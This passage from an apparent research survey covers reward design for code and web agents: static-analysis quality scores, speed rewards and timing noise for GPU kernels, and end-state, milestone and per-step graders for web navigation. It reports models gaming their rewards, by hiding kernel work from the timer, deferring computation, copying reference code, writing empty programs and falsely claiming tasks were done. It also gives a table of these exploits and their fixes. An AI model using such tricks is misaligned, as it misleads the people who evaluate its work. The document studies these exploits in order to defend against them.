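*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) combined computed search scores with a rubric based on expert knowledge to reward a policy on a document-search task. With a sparse reward, only about 6.5% of groups produced a useful update. Computed search scores gave far more groups a signal, but the policy did not get better at the task. Its searches improved only when the researchers added the rubric, both among the top few results and further down the list. They confirmed the gain with two judges that never saw the rubric, one of them from a different model family than the training judge.

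## Scoring the readability, maintainability and speed of working code

The people who take over a program have to read it, change it and pay for its running time. Passing tests is weak evidence that code is readable, easy to change or fast. Whether a reward needs extra terms for these qualities depends on how often agents write working code that nobody wants to keep.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

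In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches answered bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for unfair tests, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged (accepted into the main code). They were not told which patches came from a model.

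The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR counts 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, they would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the models scored 24 percentage points lower on average than they did on the tests. Some refusals were for verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions, which a reward for code quality would help with. It would not help with the others, where the patch broke other code or did not solve the reported problem and the tests had missed the fault.

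The exact share is uncertain because, with 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after review. The newest model dates from September 2025. METR found that the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, so current agents probably do better.

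*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later benchmark from the company Cognition, with 150 tasks by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who also listed what a patch must satisfy before they would merge it. In one task, the agent has to send all warnings through a new function called LOG_WARNING. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer counted this as a reason to refuse the patch.

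Records of real merges are a weaker guide, because a grader trained to predict them would pick up much besides code quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests (proposed changes) by agents and traced 17% of the rejections to failed builds or tests and 31% to problems with the request itself, such as duplicating other work or adding an unwanted feature. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study that found no visible reason for a third of 717 rejections. It also cites an older study of 659,501 pull requests, in which the submitter's ties to the project raised the chance of acceptance more than the presence of tests did.

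### What static analysis can count

Static analysis takes little compute and needs no task-specific tests. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) used a compiler's static analysis as a reward, mainly to avoid errors. The same approach can score several aspects of code quality, but a policy can raise each score without improving the code.

| Measure | What the tool counts | What it misses | How to improve the number alone |
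|---|---|---|---|
| Linter warnings | style violations, unused code, missing documentation | misleading names, poor design | add a comment that repeats the function's name, or one that switches the warning off |
| Type annotations | missing or contradictory statements of what kind of data a function takes and returns | wrong logic on the right kind of data | label everything "Any" |
| Cyclomatic complexity | independent paths through a function: its decisions plus one | how hard the whole program is to follow | split a function into pieces that make sense only together |
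| Duplication | repeated stretches of code | the same logic in different words | rename variables, or merge unrelated functions behind a switch |
| Known security flaws | dangerous calls, and paths by which untrusted input reaches them | flaws for which the tool has no pattern | route the input through a step that the tool mistakes for cleaning |

For example, a function with twelve decisions has a complexity of 13, which many tools flag as too high. If the policy splits it into four functions with three decisions each, each has a complexity of 4 and the warning disappears. The program still makes twelve decisions, and the reader now has to jump between four functions to follow them.

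Some of these tricks are easy to block. Before running the tools, the grader can delete comments that switch off warnings, and the Python type checker mypy has a setting that reports uses of "Any". Needless splitting is harder to catch because the tool gives a sensible split and a pointless one the same score, so a judge or a person has to tell them apart.

For repository work, a grader can also check the patch itself. FrontierCode limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. It also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they have to fail. An agent could pass this check with a test that only looks for the name of a new function, since the old code doesn't contain it. To find such gaps, Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to pass with a deliberately bad solution.

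### A quality library as the reward

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined existing tools and some new checks into one library for Python. It looks for problems of maintainability, security, performance and reliability, and gives each finding a weight by severity: 0.5 for information, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If W is the sum of the weights, the quality score is

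r = 1 / (1 + W)

| Findings | W | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.00 |
| one low | 1 | 0.50 |
| one medium | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| one critical | 10 | 0.09 |
| ten low | 10 | 0.09 |
| one critical and ten low | 20 | 0.05 |

The first finding lowers the score far more than any later one. A single minor warning in an otherwise clean program halves the score, while a critical flaw in a program that already has ten minor warnings lowers it by only 0.04. The formula also doesn't adjust for program length, so a long program will tend to score worse than a short one with the same density of problems.

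The reward was 0.2 times a format score, plus 0.3 times the pass rate on the tests, plus 0.5 times the quality score. With these weights, an empty code block could earn more than a working program. If the library finds nothing wrong with an empty block, the block earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while a program that passes every test but has one medium finding earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64.

Standard collections of short programming problems left too little room for solutions to differ in style, so Robeyns and Aitchison had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 new problems. Each gives the policy poor code to improve. One starter program needlessly computes a cryptographic hash of every category name and never closes its log file. They trained each of three small models twice with GRPO, once with the quality score in the reward and once without, and tested them on held-out problems.

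| Model | Quality, without → with | Correctness, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness holds for Qwen and Llama, but not for OLMo, whose correctness fell by more than a quarter. Training did not prevent this because quality had a weight of 0.5 in the reward and correctness only 0.3. OLMo's gain in quality added 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.037 and its loss in correctness subtracted 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.026, so together the two changes raised the reward.

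To test whether the score reflected real quality, they showed human experts anonymous pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order, and asked which was better. The experts chose the solution from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is unusually good evidence for a quality reward, because most studies report only the score used in training.

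The experts' choices still leave some doubt about what they preferred. The quality-trained Qwen model also wrote more correct programs, which may account for some of those choices. The library rewards type annotations and tidy layout, which are also easy to notice at a glance. In one published sample, the quality-trained model hashes the data with MD5, an outdated method, and never uses the result. The library checks for both unused variables and weak hashes, so training did not remove every fault that the reward covered.

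### Program analysis together with unit tests

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with a system called REAL. At first the reward measured only quality, and the policy learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no flaws. REAL therefore averages two scores. The quality score is 1 if a detector finds no problem and 0 otherwise, and the functional score is the share of unit tests that the program passes. A program that doesn't run earns −1.

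For maintainability, the detector is mypy. For security, Yao and colleagues wrote their own, which traces how data moves through a program. It covers 18 kinds of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program passes them on. To find this weakness, the detector looks for a path from user input to a database call with no safeguard in between. It also flags doubtful cases, which pushes the policy towards code that is easy to verify as well as safe.

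They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with PPO on three collections: general security tasks (655 training problems), database queries (339) and algorithmic problems with a type check (2,038). They also trained each model with only one of the two scores. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results as percentages of the test problems.

| Task | Reward | Passes all tests | Passes the detector | Passes both |
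|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | no training | 29.9 | 39.0 | 11.0 |
| | tests only | 78.0 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| | quality only | 34.1 | 83.5 | 28.7 |
| | both (REAL) | 75.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 |
| Database queries | no training | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| | tests only | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| | quality only | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| | both (REAL) | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |
| Maintainability | no training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
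| | tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| | quality only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| | both (REAL) | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

The risk of rewarding tests alone is clearest in the database queries. Before training, 88.2% of the model's programs passed the security check. After training with only the tests as the reward, 5.9% did, presumably because pasting user input straight into a query is the simplest way to get the right answer. When the reward included both scores, the security problem disappeared and correctness was about one point lower.

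Smaller models lost more of their ability to pass tests. On the general security tasks, the 0.5-billion-parameter model passed the tests on 73.2% of problems when trained only to pass tests, and on 58.5% when trained with REAL. Its combined result was better after supervised training on safe example solutions (45.7%) than after REAL (39.6%). When Yao and colleagues trained the same model only for maintainability, 99.8% of its programs passed the type check, but only 4.4% passed the tests, down from 19.7% before training.

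The quality figures call for some caution, because the detector that supplied the reward also marked the final programs, and no person reviewed them. On the maintainability tasks, much of the rise from 15.8% to 92.3% may come from adding type annotations, which are useful but a small part of what maintainers mean by quality. The same problem affects a comparison between the detector and hand-written security tests as the source of the quality score. Training with the detector gave much better combined results (61.6% against 31.7% on the general security tasks), but the detector also measured them. The better evidence is that programs from the detector-trained model also passed the ordinary tests more often (75.6% against 63.4%).

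Neither experiment had an agent work in a large repository, where most of the rejections in METR's study occurred. A type checker would not flag the warning code that FrontierCode's maintainer rejected.

### How far reviewers agree

A readability score cannot be more consistent than the people it imitates. METR's figure of 68% roughly measures that consistency, since a maintainer of the same project had already accepted every one of those human patches. Some of the disagreement has other causes, because the reviewers saw old issues and could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and a project's standards change over time.

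The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and put about 85% of the human patches at 80% or more. They seem to agree fairly well on whether a patch is nearly right and less well on whether the remaining flaws justify refusing it. This is a reason to score readability in a few broad levels, and to be suspicious of a grader that scores two similar programs a hundredth of a point apart, a difference that GRPO can turn into a full-size advantage.

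These estimates are indirect because METR assigned each patch to one maintainer, and Robeyns and Aitchison don't report how often their experts agreed with one another. A designer who wants to reward readability could have two or three reviewers compare the same hundred pairs of programs before training. If the reviewers agree on 75% of the pairs, a judge that matches one reviewer 75% of the time agrees with that reviewer as often as another reviewer would.

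### Paying for speed

Running time looks easier, because a clock gives a number that nobody disputes. But a program that does nothing is very fast, so a speed reward has to depend on correctness. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, pay it only to programs that pass every test:

r = clip(1 − t / t_ref, 0, 1)

Here t is the program's running time, t_ref is the running time of a reference solution, and "clip" replaces negative values with 0. If the reference takes 1.0 second, a correct program scores 0.4 if it takes 0.6 seconds, 0.1 if it takes 0.9 seconds, and 0 if it takes 1.5 seconds. An incorrect program scores 0 however fast it runs. Hu and colleagues give the speed score a weight of 0.2 and passing all tests a weight of 0.6, so the 0.6-second program gets 0.08 for its speed.

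Most work on speed rewards concerns GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. A common source of tasks is KernelBench, which gives the model working code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and asks for a faster replacement. Researchers in this area have used other formulas, again only for correct programs:

- Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, use 1 + min(t_ref / t, 3). The cap keeps a rare timing error from producing a huge reward.
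- Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, put the speed-up s = t_ref / t through an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s)).
- Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, score a benchmark by how close a kernel comes to t_min, the shortest time that the hardware allows: (t_ref − t_min) / ((t − t_min) + (t_ref − t_min)).

The table compares the formulas for a reference time of 1.0 second. The last column assumes a hardware limit of 0.05 seconds.

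| Running time | Share of time saved | Capped speed-up | S-curve | Closeness to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 0 | 1.50 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 s | 0 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 s | 0.40 | 2.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 s | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 s | 0.95 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The share of time saved does not distinguish among programs slower than the reference, which are what a weak policy writes at first. The capped speed-up does distinguish among them, but it gives a fivefold and a twentyfold improvement the same score. Comparing a program with the hardware limit is useful because the reference itself may be slow. A kernel can be ten times as fast as the reference and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware requires. For the kernels that Lin and colleagues tested, the speed-up over PyTorch had a correlation of only 0.10 with the distance from the hardware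 limit.

It is hard to say how much the speed term helped in CorrGRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct programs that beat the reference was 44.4% before training, 44.7% after ordinary GRPO, and 51.4% after CorrGRPO, which scales the advantages differently. But the models solved only 34 to 55 of the 228 test problems, so the seven-point difference could easily be chance.

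### Timing noise and paired measurement

A program rarely takes exactly the same time on two runs. Processors change their clock speed with temperature, other programs compete for memory, and a second run is often faster because the data are already in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor.

GRPO amplifies this noise. Suppose the policy writes four correct and equally fast programs, whose measured times are 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.61 seconds against a reference of 1.0. Their speed rewards are 0.42, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.39. If nothing else differs, their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update then strongly favours the first program, even though its time was lower only by chance.

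Gradual changes in the machine's speed can also reverse a result. Suppose a program really needs 0.9 seconds and the reference 1.0, but the machine is 20% slower when the program runs. The grader measures 1.08 seconds and gives no reward. *Paired measurement* runs the two right after each other, so that a slowdown affects both. The times are then 1.08 and 1.2 seconds, and the program receives its reward of 0.1 because their ratio is still 0.9. Alternating or randomising the order prevents either one from always benefiting from a warm cache. Repetition reduces the remaining random error with the square root of the number of pairs, so sixteen pairs cut it to a quarter. For their final evaluation, Hu and colleagues used eight paired rounds on the same processor core and alternated the order.

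The most thorough protocol comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, who trained a model to write faster kernels:

1. Each evaluation has a GPU to itself, because sharing made the times vary much more.
2. The grader runs the reference and the candidate in pairs, in random order, for 30 minutes.
3. It divides the measured speed-ups into seven batches, averages each batch, and discards the evaluation if the averages differ too much.
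4. The reward is the median of the seven averages, rounded towards 1, so that 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
5. If the speed-up is above 3, or more than twice the previous record, a second GPU has to confirm it to within 10%.

At half an hour per program, timing alone would take 512 GPU-hours for an update with 1,024 programs, as in the pass-rate study described earlier. Tehrani and colleagues use the median of 100 timed runs. They leave out problems that take less than a millisecond, because noise would hide any improvement, and those that take more than a second, because they would slow training. They also store evaluation results and reuse them when the policy writes the same kernel again, ignoring differences in layout and comments, which saved 228 hours of measurement over three weeks.

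### Kernels that beat the clock without running faster

Careful measurement protects against noise, but a policy can still learn to exploit the way speed is measured. In the first CUDA-L1 training run, the average speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, but Li, Wang and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 kernels exploited a flaw in the timer. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, and the KernelBench timer measured only the main one. These kernels ran their work on additional streams, so the timer stopped before the work was finished.

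They changed the timer to wait for every stream. With this and other fixes, the average speed-up over the reference was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. Users on GitHub found another exploit, in which some programs returned an object that looked like a result but contained no numbers yet. The arithmetic ran only when the correctness check read the object, after the timer had stopped.

Lin and colleagues saw the same tricks, and several more, when they had agents optimize kernels for their benchmark. The agents, which were not being trained, could submit solutions repeatedly and see the scores. The graders flagged 14.5% of their submissions as gaming. The table lists the main exploits from the two projects and their fixes.

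| Exploit | Why the kernel seems fast | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden streams or threads | the work happens where the timer doesn't look | wait for all streams, or forbid extra ones |
| Delayed computation | the work happens during the correctness check | accept only ordinary results that occupy memory |
| Stored results | the kernel computes once and then returns the old answer | new inputs and new memory addresses for every run |
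| Altered timer | the program replaces the function that reads the clock | check that the function is still the original |
| Lower precision | 16-bit arithmetic is faster than the required 32-bit | stricter limits on numerical error |

Lin and colleagues forbid extra streams, but this also rules out legitimate kernels that would benefit from them. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead keeps the clock and the accuracy check in separate processes that the kernel can't reach, and measures the kernel inside a complete AI system.

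An implausibly good result is a reason to check for gaming. Lin and colleagues inspect any kernel that seems to run faster than the hardware limit. Li, Wang and colleagues have a second model examine any solution with a sudden jump in reward, and they show that model the three most similar exploits from a growing collection. A large speed-up shouldn't automatically score zero, because some are genuine. In one KernelBench task, the reference code multiplies a full matrix by a diagonal one. CUDA-L1 learned to scale the rows directly, which gives the same answer 64 times as fast.

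Other exploits avoid the work of writing a useful kernel without tampering with the timing. *Kevin* (2025) describes small models that copied the PyTorch reference, which is always correct. When a model cannot yet write a working kernel, the copies are the only programs in the group that earn a reward, so GRPO gives them large advantages. A stronger starting model helped, as did a rule that gives a reward of 0 to any answer that still uses PyTorch's own functions.

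Liu and colleagues check whether a new kernel runs. Some programs defined a kernel but never called it, or called it only in one of PyTorch's two operating modes. Their grader records every kernel that the GPU executes and marks a program as wrong if it records none. Without this check, training stopped improving after about 50 steps.

The GPT-5 model that Tehrani and colleagues trained sometimes wrote kernels that ran but did nothing useful. PyTorch did the whole computation, and the kernel only copied the result, added zeros to it or multiplied it by one. The team first traces whether the program can reach its kernel at all, and then has another copy of GPT-5 look for such empty operations. With these checks, the share of correct kernels rose from 43.7% to 77.0% during training. The share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%, partly because the reward for matching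 the compiler's speed is already more than half the maximum.

Liu and colleagues call a milder form of the same behaviour *lazy optimization*. The policy writes a real kernel for some trivial step, such as a final sum, and leaves the time-consuming steps to PyTorch. In one example, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time, compared with 86% in a better solution to the same task. Both solutions are correct, and the speed reward barely distinguishes a kernel that gives no speedup from one that gives a small speedup. Liu and colleagues therefore add the kernel's share of the total running time to the reward, and discard most training samples in which that share is below about a third.

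This addition could encourage the policy to slow its kernel down, since a slower kernel takes up a larger share of the running time. Usually that would lower the total reward. If the new kernel takes half of the running time and the policy makes it twice as slow, its share rises by 0.17 but the speed-up falls by 0.33. Above the cap, however, slowing down doesn't reduce the reward for speed-up, so a program with a fivefold speed-up could slow its kernel until the speed-up is threefold and get a higher total reward. Liu and colleagues say that current models rarely exceed threefold, so this matters little for now, but a better policy would need a higher cap.

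The extra term raised the share of kernels with a substantial speed-up. On tasks that combine several operations, the share of an 8-billion-parameter model's kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference rose from 5.6% to 20.0% over the whole of its reinforcement learning, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 25.6%. The reference was PyTorch in its ordinary mode, which runs one operation at a time. When Liu and colleagues switched on PyTorch's own compiler for the reference, the larger model's share fell to 1.9%, and GPT-5's fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. A user could have gained most of the models' speed-up by adding one line to the original program.

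## Scoring web navigation: end states, milestones and single steps

A grader can run a finished program repeatedly, but a session on a website happens only once. The grader has to judge success from what the session leaves behind, which is a last page, sometimes a written answer, and a few changed records in the site's database. Many routes can be valid, and pages change between visits.

Some actions also can't be undone. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, point out that a model can write several solutions to a mathematics problem and keep the best one, but it can't do the same when booking non-refundable plane tickets. Developers therefore train agents on copies of websites that they can reset after each rollout. WebArena, a common set of such copies, includes a shop, a forum, a map and the code-hosting site GitLab. The agent sees each page as a screenshot, an *accessibility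 tree* (a text list of the page's buttons, links and fields), or both.

Web navigation tasks can take many steps. In the tasks that Kim and colleagues collected, the median was about 5 steps for easy tasks, 9 for medium ones and 20 for hard ones, and some took more than 40.

### Checking the end state

An end-state check compares the result with the request and ignores the steps the agent took. WebArena and its visual counterpart, VisualWebArena, do this with rules that can match the agent's answer against an expected text, check the address of the final page, or run a small program that looks for certain content on a page.

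*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such rules and language-model judges agree with people. Six researchers who work on web agents decided whether each of 1,302 runs, by four models on five benchmarks, had succeeded. Where two of them checked the same runs, they agreed on 89.3%.

| Grader | Accepted runs that really succeeded | Successful runs that it accepted |
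|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3, accessibility tree | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The rules mostly err by rejecting successful runs, while the judges mostly err by accepting failed ones. In one task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence ending in "Acadia National Park" fails, because the rule accepts only the name.

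Such rejections can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The rule-based success rates were 25.6% and 29.5%, which reverses the order. The GPT-4o judge overrated both, at 50.0% and 52.6%.

The judges often believed the agent's own account. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon figure on the box. The agent put a box of Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had purchased the cereal. The shop's order records would have shown that no purchase had been made. Another agent opened the wrong product and claimed in its reasoning that it was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. A policy in training could learn to write such claims, much as policies learned self-praise in the experiments described earlier.

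The table's first column also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 30 of 100 runs are successful. At the rates in the table, the rules reward about 17 of them along with 3 failures, and the GPT-4o judge rewards 25 along with 11 failures. If a weak policy succeeds in only 5 of 100 runs, and each grader accepts the same shares of successes and failures as before, the rules reward about 3 successes and 4 failures. The judge rewards about 4 successes and 15 failures, so most of the runs it reinforces are failures. The real figures may be better, since a weak policy's failures are often obvious and newer judges probably make fewer mistakes. But a developer should measure the grader on runs from the model to be trained, because a benchmark with stronger agents will make the grader look too good.

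### Paying for milestones

Even a perfect end-state check gives only one number for a whole run. Milestone rewards give the agent credit for reaching subgoals, but someone has to identify the subgoals, and a program has to detect when the agent reaches one.

*PROGRM* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how much of a task the agent has completed, from 0 to 1. To get training labels, the researchers compare successful runs of the same task and extract the longest sequence of actions common to those runs, which they call a recipe. Runs that took clearly different routes get separate recipes. If a recipe has four actions, a step that matches the third gets a label of 0.75, and so do later steps until the agent reaches the fourth. Failed runs get labels in the same way, so a run that completed three of the four actions ends at 0.75.

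The reward for a step is the increase in predicted progress:

r = Prog(current state) − Prog(previous state)

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks in the Android app of WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, and tested it on 150 other tasks. It solved 56.0% of them after supervised training and 58.7% after reinforcement learning with a reward model that predicts only success or failure. With ProgRM instead, it solved 59.3%, which is one more task. When ProgRM learned from milestones supplied by the test environment, it solved 62.0%, five more tasks than with the success-or-failure model.

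Part of the gain may have little to do with rewarding single steps. The outcome model scored a failure as a success in 22% of all runs, compared with 7.3% and 1.3% for the two versions of ProgRM. A more accurate outcome model might have helped just as much.

**Subgoals from a stronger model.** Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a method from Google DeepMind called MiRA. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the subgoals for each task and checks which ones the agent has reached. Between subgoals, the progress label rises evenly. If a successful nine-step run reaches the first two of its three subgoals at steps 2 and 4, its label is 0.5 at step 3 and 0.87 at step 7, and it reaches 1 at the end. A second model, P, learns to predict these labels, and the agent receives

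r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is 1 for final success and 0 otherwise, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and α is 0.3.

Wang and colleagues tested the subgoals before relying on them. Among runs that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. But only 60% of successful runs had completed every subgoal, so a grader that required all of them would have rejected two in five successful runs. The share of subgoals completed predicted success better. A randomly chosen successful run had a higher share than a randomly chosen failed run about 84% of the time.

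On WebArena-Lite, a cleaned-up selection of 165 WebArena tasks, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters solved 30.9% after supervised training and 43.0% after MiRA. MiRA without the progress term levelled off at about 35%. This is the clearest evidence for milestone rewards on the web, because the two versions differ only in that term and the comparison averages three trials.

MiRA's agent got stuck in loops in about 21% of runs, compared with 25% for an agent trained with WebRL, an earlier method that rewards only outcomes. But it stopped with a wrong result more often than the WebRL agent, in about 31% of runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge of final success, which often checked that the agent had reached the right page without checking its answer. The milestones brought the agent to the end of the task, where this weak check rewarded it for stopping.

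*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADMIRE, in which a language model summarises a successful run as a list of milestones and revises the list during training when the policy finds a better route. A small text-comparison model measures how similar the description of each action is to the next milestone. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward equal to the similarity, and its actions are then compared with the following milestone. The agent can therefore be rewarded for each milestone only once, and only in order.

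In a successful run, only steps that hit a milestone earn a reward on top of the one for success. In a failed run that reached k of K milestones, every step earns k/K, plus a bonus if it hit a milestone. The weight of all these rewards shrinks as training goes on.

| Method and test | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward | With milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgRM, WikiHow app | 56.0% | 58.7% | 59.3% or 62.0% |
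| MiRA, WebArena-Lite | 30.9% | about 35% | 43.0% |
| ADMIRE, AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 32.8% | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| ADMIRE, WebShop (online shopping) | not reported | 50.0% | 57.0% |

The two ADMIRE rows use GRPO. Revising the milestones seems to matter less than having them. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% over two phone benchmarks with a fixed list written by people, and 52.6% with the changing list. Removing the k/K credit from failed runs hurt performance more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tried.

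That credit is also the crudest part of the method. If a run completes three of four milestones and then buys the wrong ticket, the purchase gets 0.75 like every other step. The text comparison also uses only the description of an action and does not check whether the click had any effect on the page.

### Checklists for every step

Kim and colleagues trained a model, Web-Shepherd, to write a checklist for a task and then grade each proposed action against it. To train it, they had people demonstrate tasks on real websites, and GPT-4o turned each demonstration into a checklist. Several models also suggested other actions at each step, and those left after filtering serve as examples of wrong actions. The dataset has about 40,000 annotated steps. The checklists are deliberately coarse. For example, setting two filters counts as one item, "filtering", so that their order doesn't matter.

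For each of the L items on a checklist, the model can answer "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score uses the probabilities of these words:

r = (1/L) × Σ [P("Yes") + 0.5 × P("In Progress")]

Suppose the checklist for a flight has four items, and the agent is looking at the search results. For finding flights on the right date, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "In Progress" 0.1, so the item scores 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. For choosing the cheapest direct flight, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, so the item scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The other two items score 0, so the action gets (0.95 + 0.5)/4, or about 0.36.

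Kim and colleagues used the score to choose among actions. At each step, GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions and the agent took the one with the highest score. This raised its success rate on WebArena-Lite from 23.6% to 34.6%. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rate rose from 31.5% to 39.4%. When GPT-4o-mini did the scoring with a checklist instead, GPT-4o's rate fell to 26.7%, so a weak grader can leave an agent with a lower success rate than it has without one.

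Web-Shepherd sometimes gave scrolling a low score even though the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. It also wrote checklist items that were impossible to complete on the website, such as using a filter that did not exist.

### Judging one action against another

In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that a checklist rewards the usual procedure even when the current page offers a shorter one. In one example, an agent has to create a GitLab milestone, a target date for a group of tasks. The direct route is through the menu entry "Issues", but Web-Shepherd preferred "Project information", which is a more typical first step but a detour here.

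In another example, the agent has to reply to a particular merge request (a proposal to change code), but the page lists several and nothing shows which one the user means. Web-Shepherd chose to open one of them, which looks like progress because "open the merge request" is a natural checklist item. WebArbiter chose to search for the right one first.

WebArbiter compares two proposed actions. It describes the current page, writes weighted criteria specific to the decision, discusses both actions and names the better one. Using pairs from Web-Shepherd's data, Zhang and colleagues first trained it to imitate explanations by OpenAI's o3 for 10,000 pairs. They then trained it on the rest with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

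The test has 1,150 steps, each with one correct action and four wrong ones, and a grader gets credit only if it picks the correct action over all four. The 7-billion-parameter WebArbiter averaged 74.6%, GPT-5 65.5% and the larger version of Web-Shepherd 43.3%. When WebArbiter chose the actions for GPT-4o-mini on WebArena-Lite, the agent's average success rate over five sites was 40.5%, against 34.3% with Web-Shepherd. Web-Shepherd, which uses a checklist, did slightly better on the shop-management site, where tasks follow a fixed pattern (45.7% against 42.9%). Some of WebArbiter's overall advantage probably comes from its longer reasoning, so these results don't isolate the effect of dropping the checklist.

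WebArbiter also makes mistakes. In one case, it had to choose between clicking on a to-do list and hovering over it, and it chose hovering as the safer action, although hovering did nothing. In another, an agent correctly explained that its aim was to set the user's status but named the wrong element on the page. WebArbiter accepted the explanation without checking the element's number, an error that outcome judges also make.

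Neither team used its grader as a training reward. WebArbiter would need some redesign to serve as one, because it compares actions on the same page, while the rollouts in a GRPO group soon end up on different pages. The training software could sample several actions at each step and reward each action by the share of comparisons it wins, but the extra comparisons would make every step take much more compute.

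### Earning the same progress twice

An agent can exploit rewards for progress by repeating the same step. If it earns 0.1 whenever it arrives at the search results page, it can leave and return ten times to earn 1.0, as much as for a finished booking. Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal and it learned to ride in circles.

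Rewarding an agent at every step for its level of progress can also make stalling more rewarding than finishing. If an agent receives Web-Shepherd's score at every step and stays on a page that scores 0.75, it collects 7.5 after ten idle steps, far more than it would get for finishing at once.

ADMIRE's pointer prevents repeated payment by keeping track of what the agent has already earned. The classical remedy needs no such record. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays a bonus for moving from s to s′:

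F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1, so all rewards count fully, and the start page has a potential of 0 and the results page 0.25. Moving to the results page adds 0.25 to the agent's reward and going back subtracts 0.25, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop.

The factor γ in the bonus matters when later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9, the agent gains 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for arriving. If it goes back one step later, it loses 0.25, which is also worth 0.225 at the start, so the loop still gains nothing. If the designer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus, as MiRA does, then with the same discounting the agent gains 0.25 and loses only 0.225, so each loop yields a small net reward.

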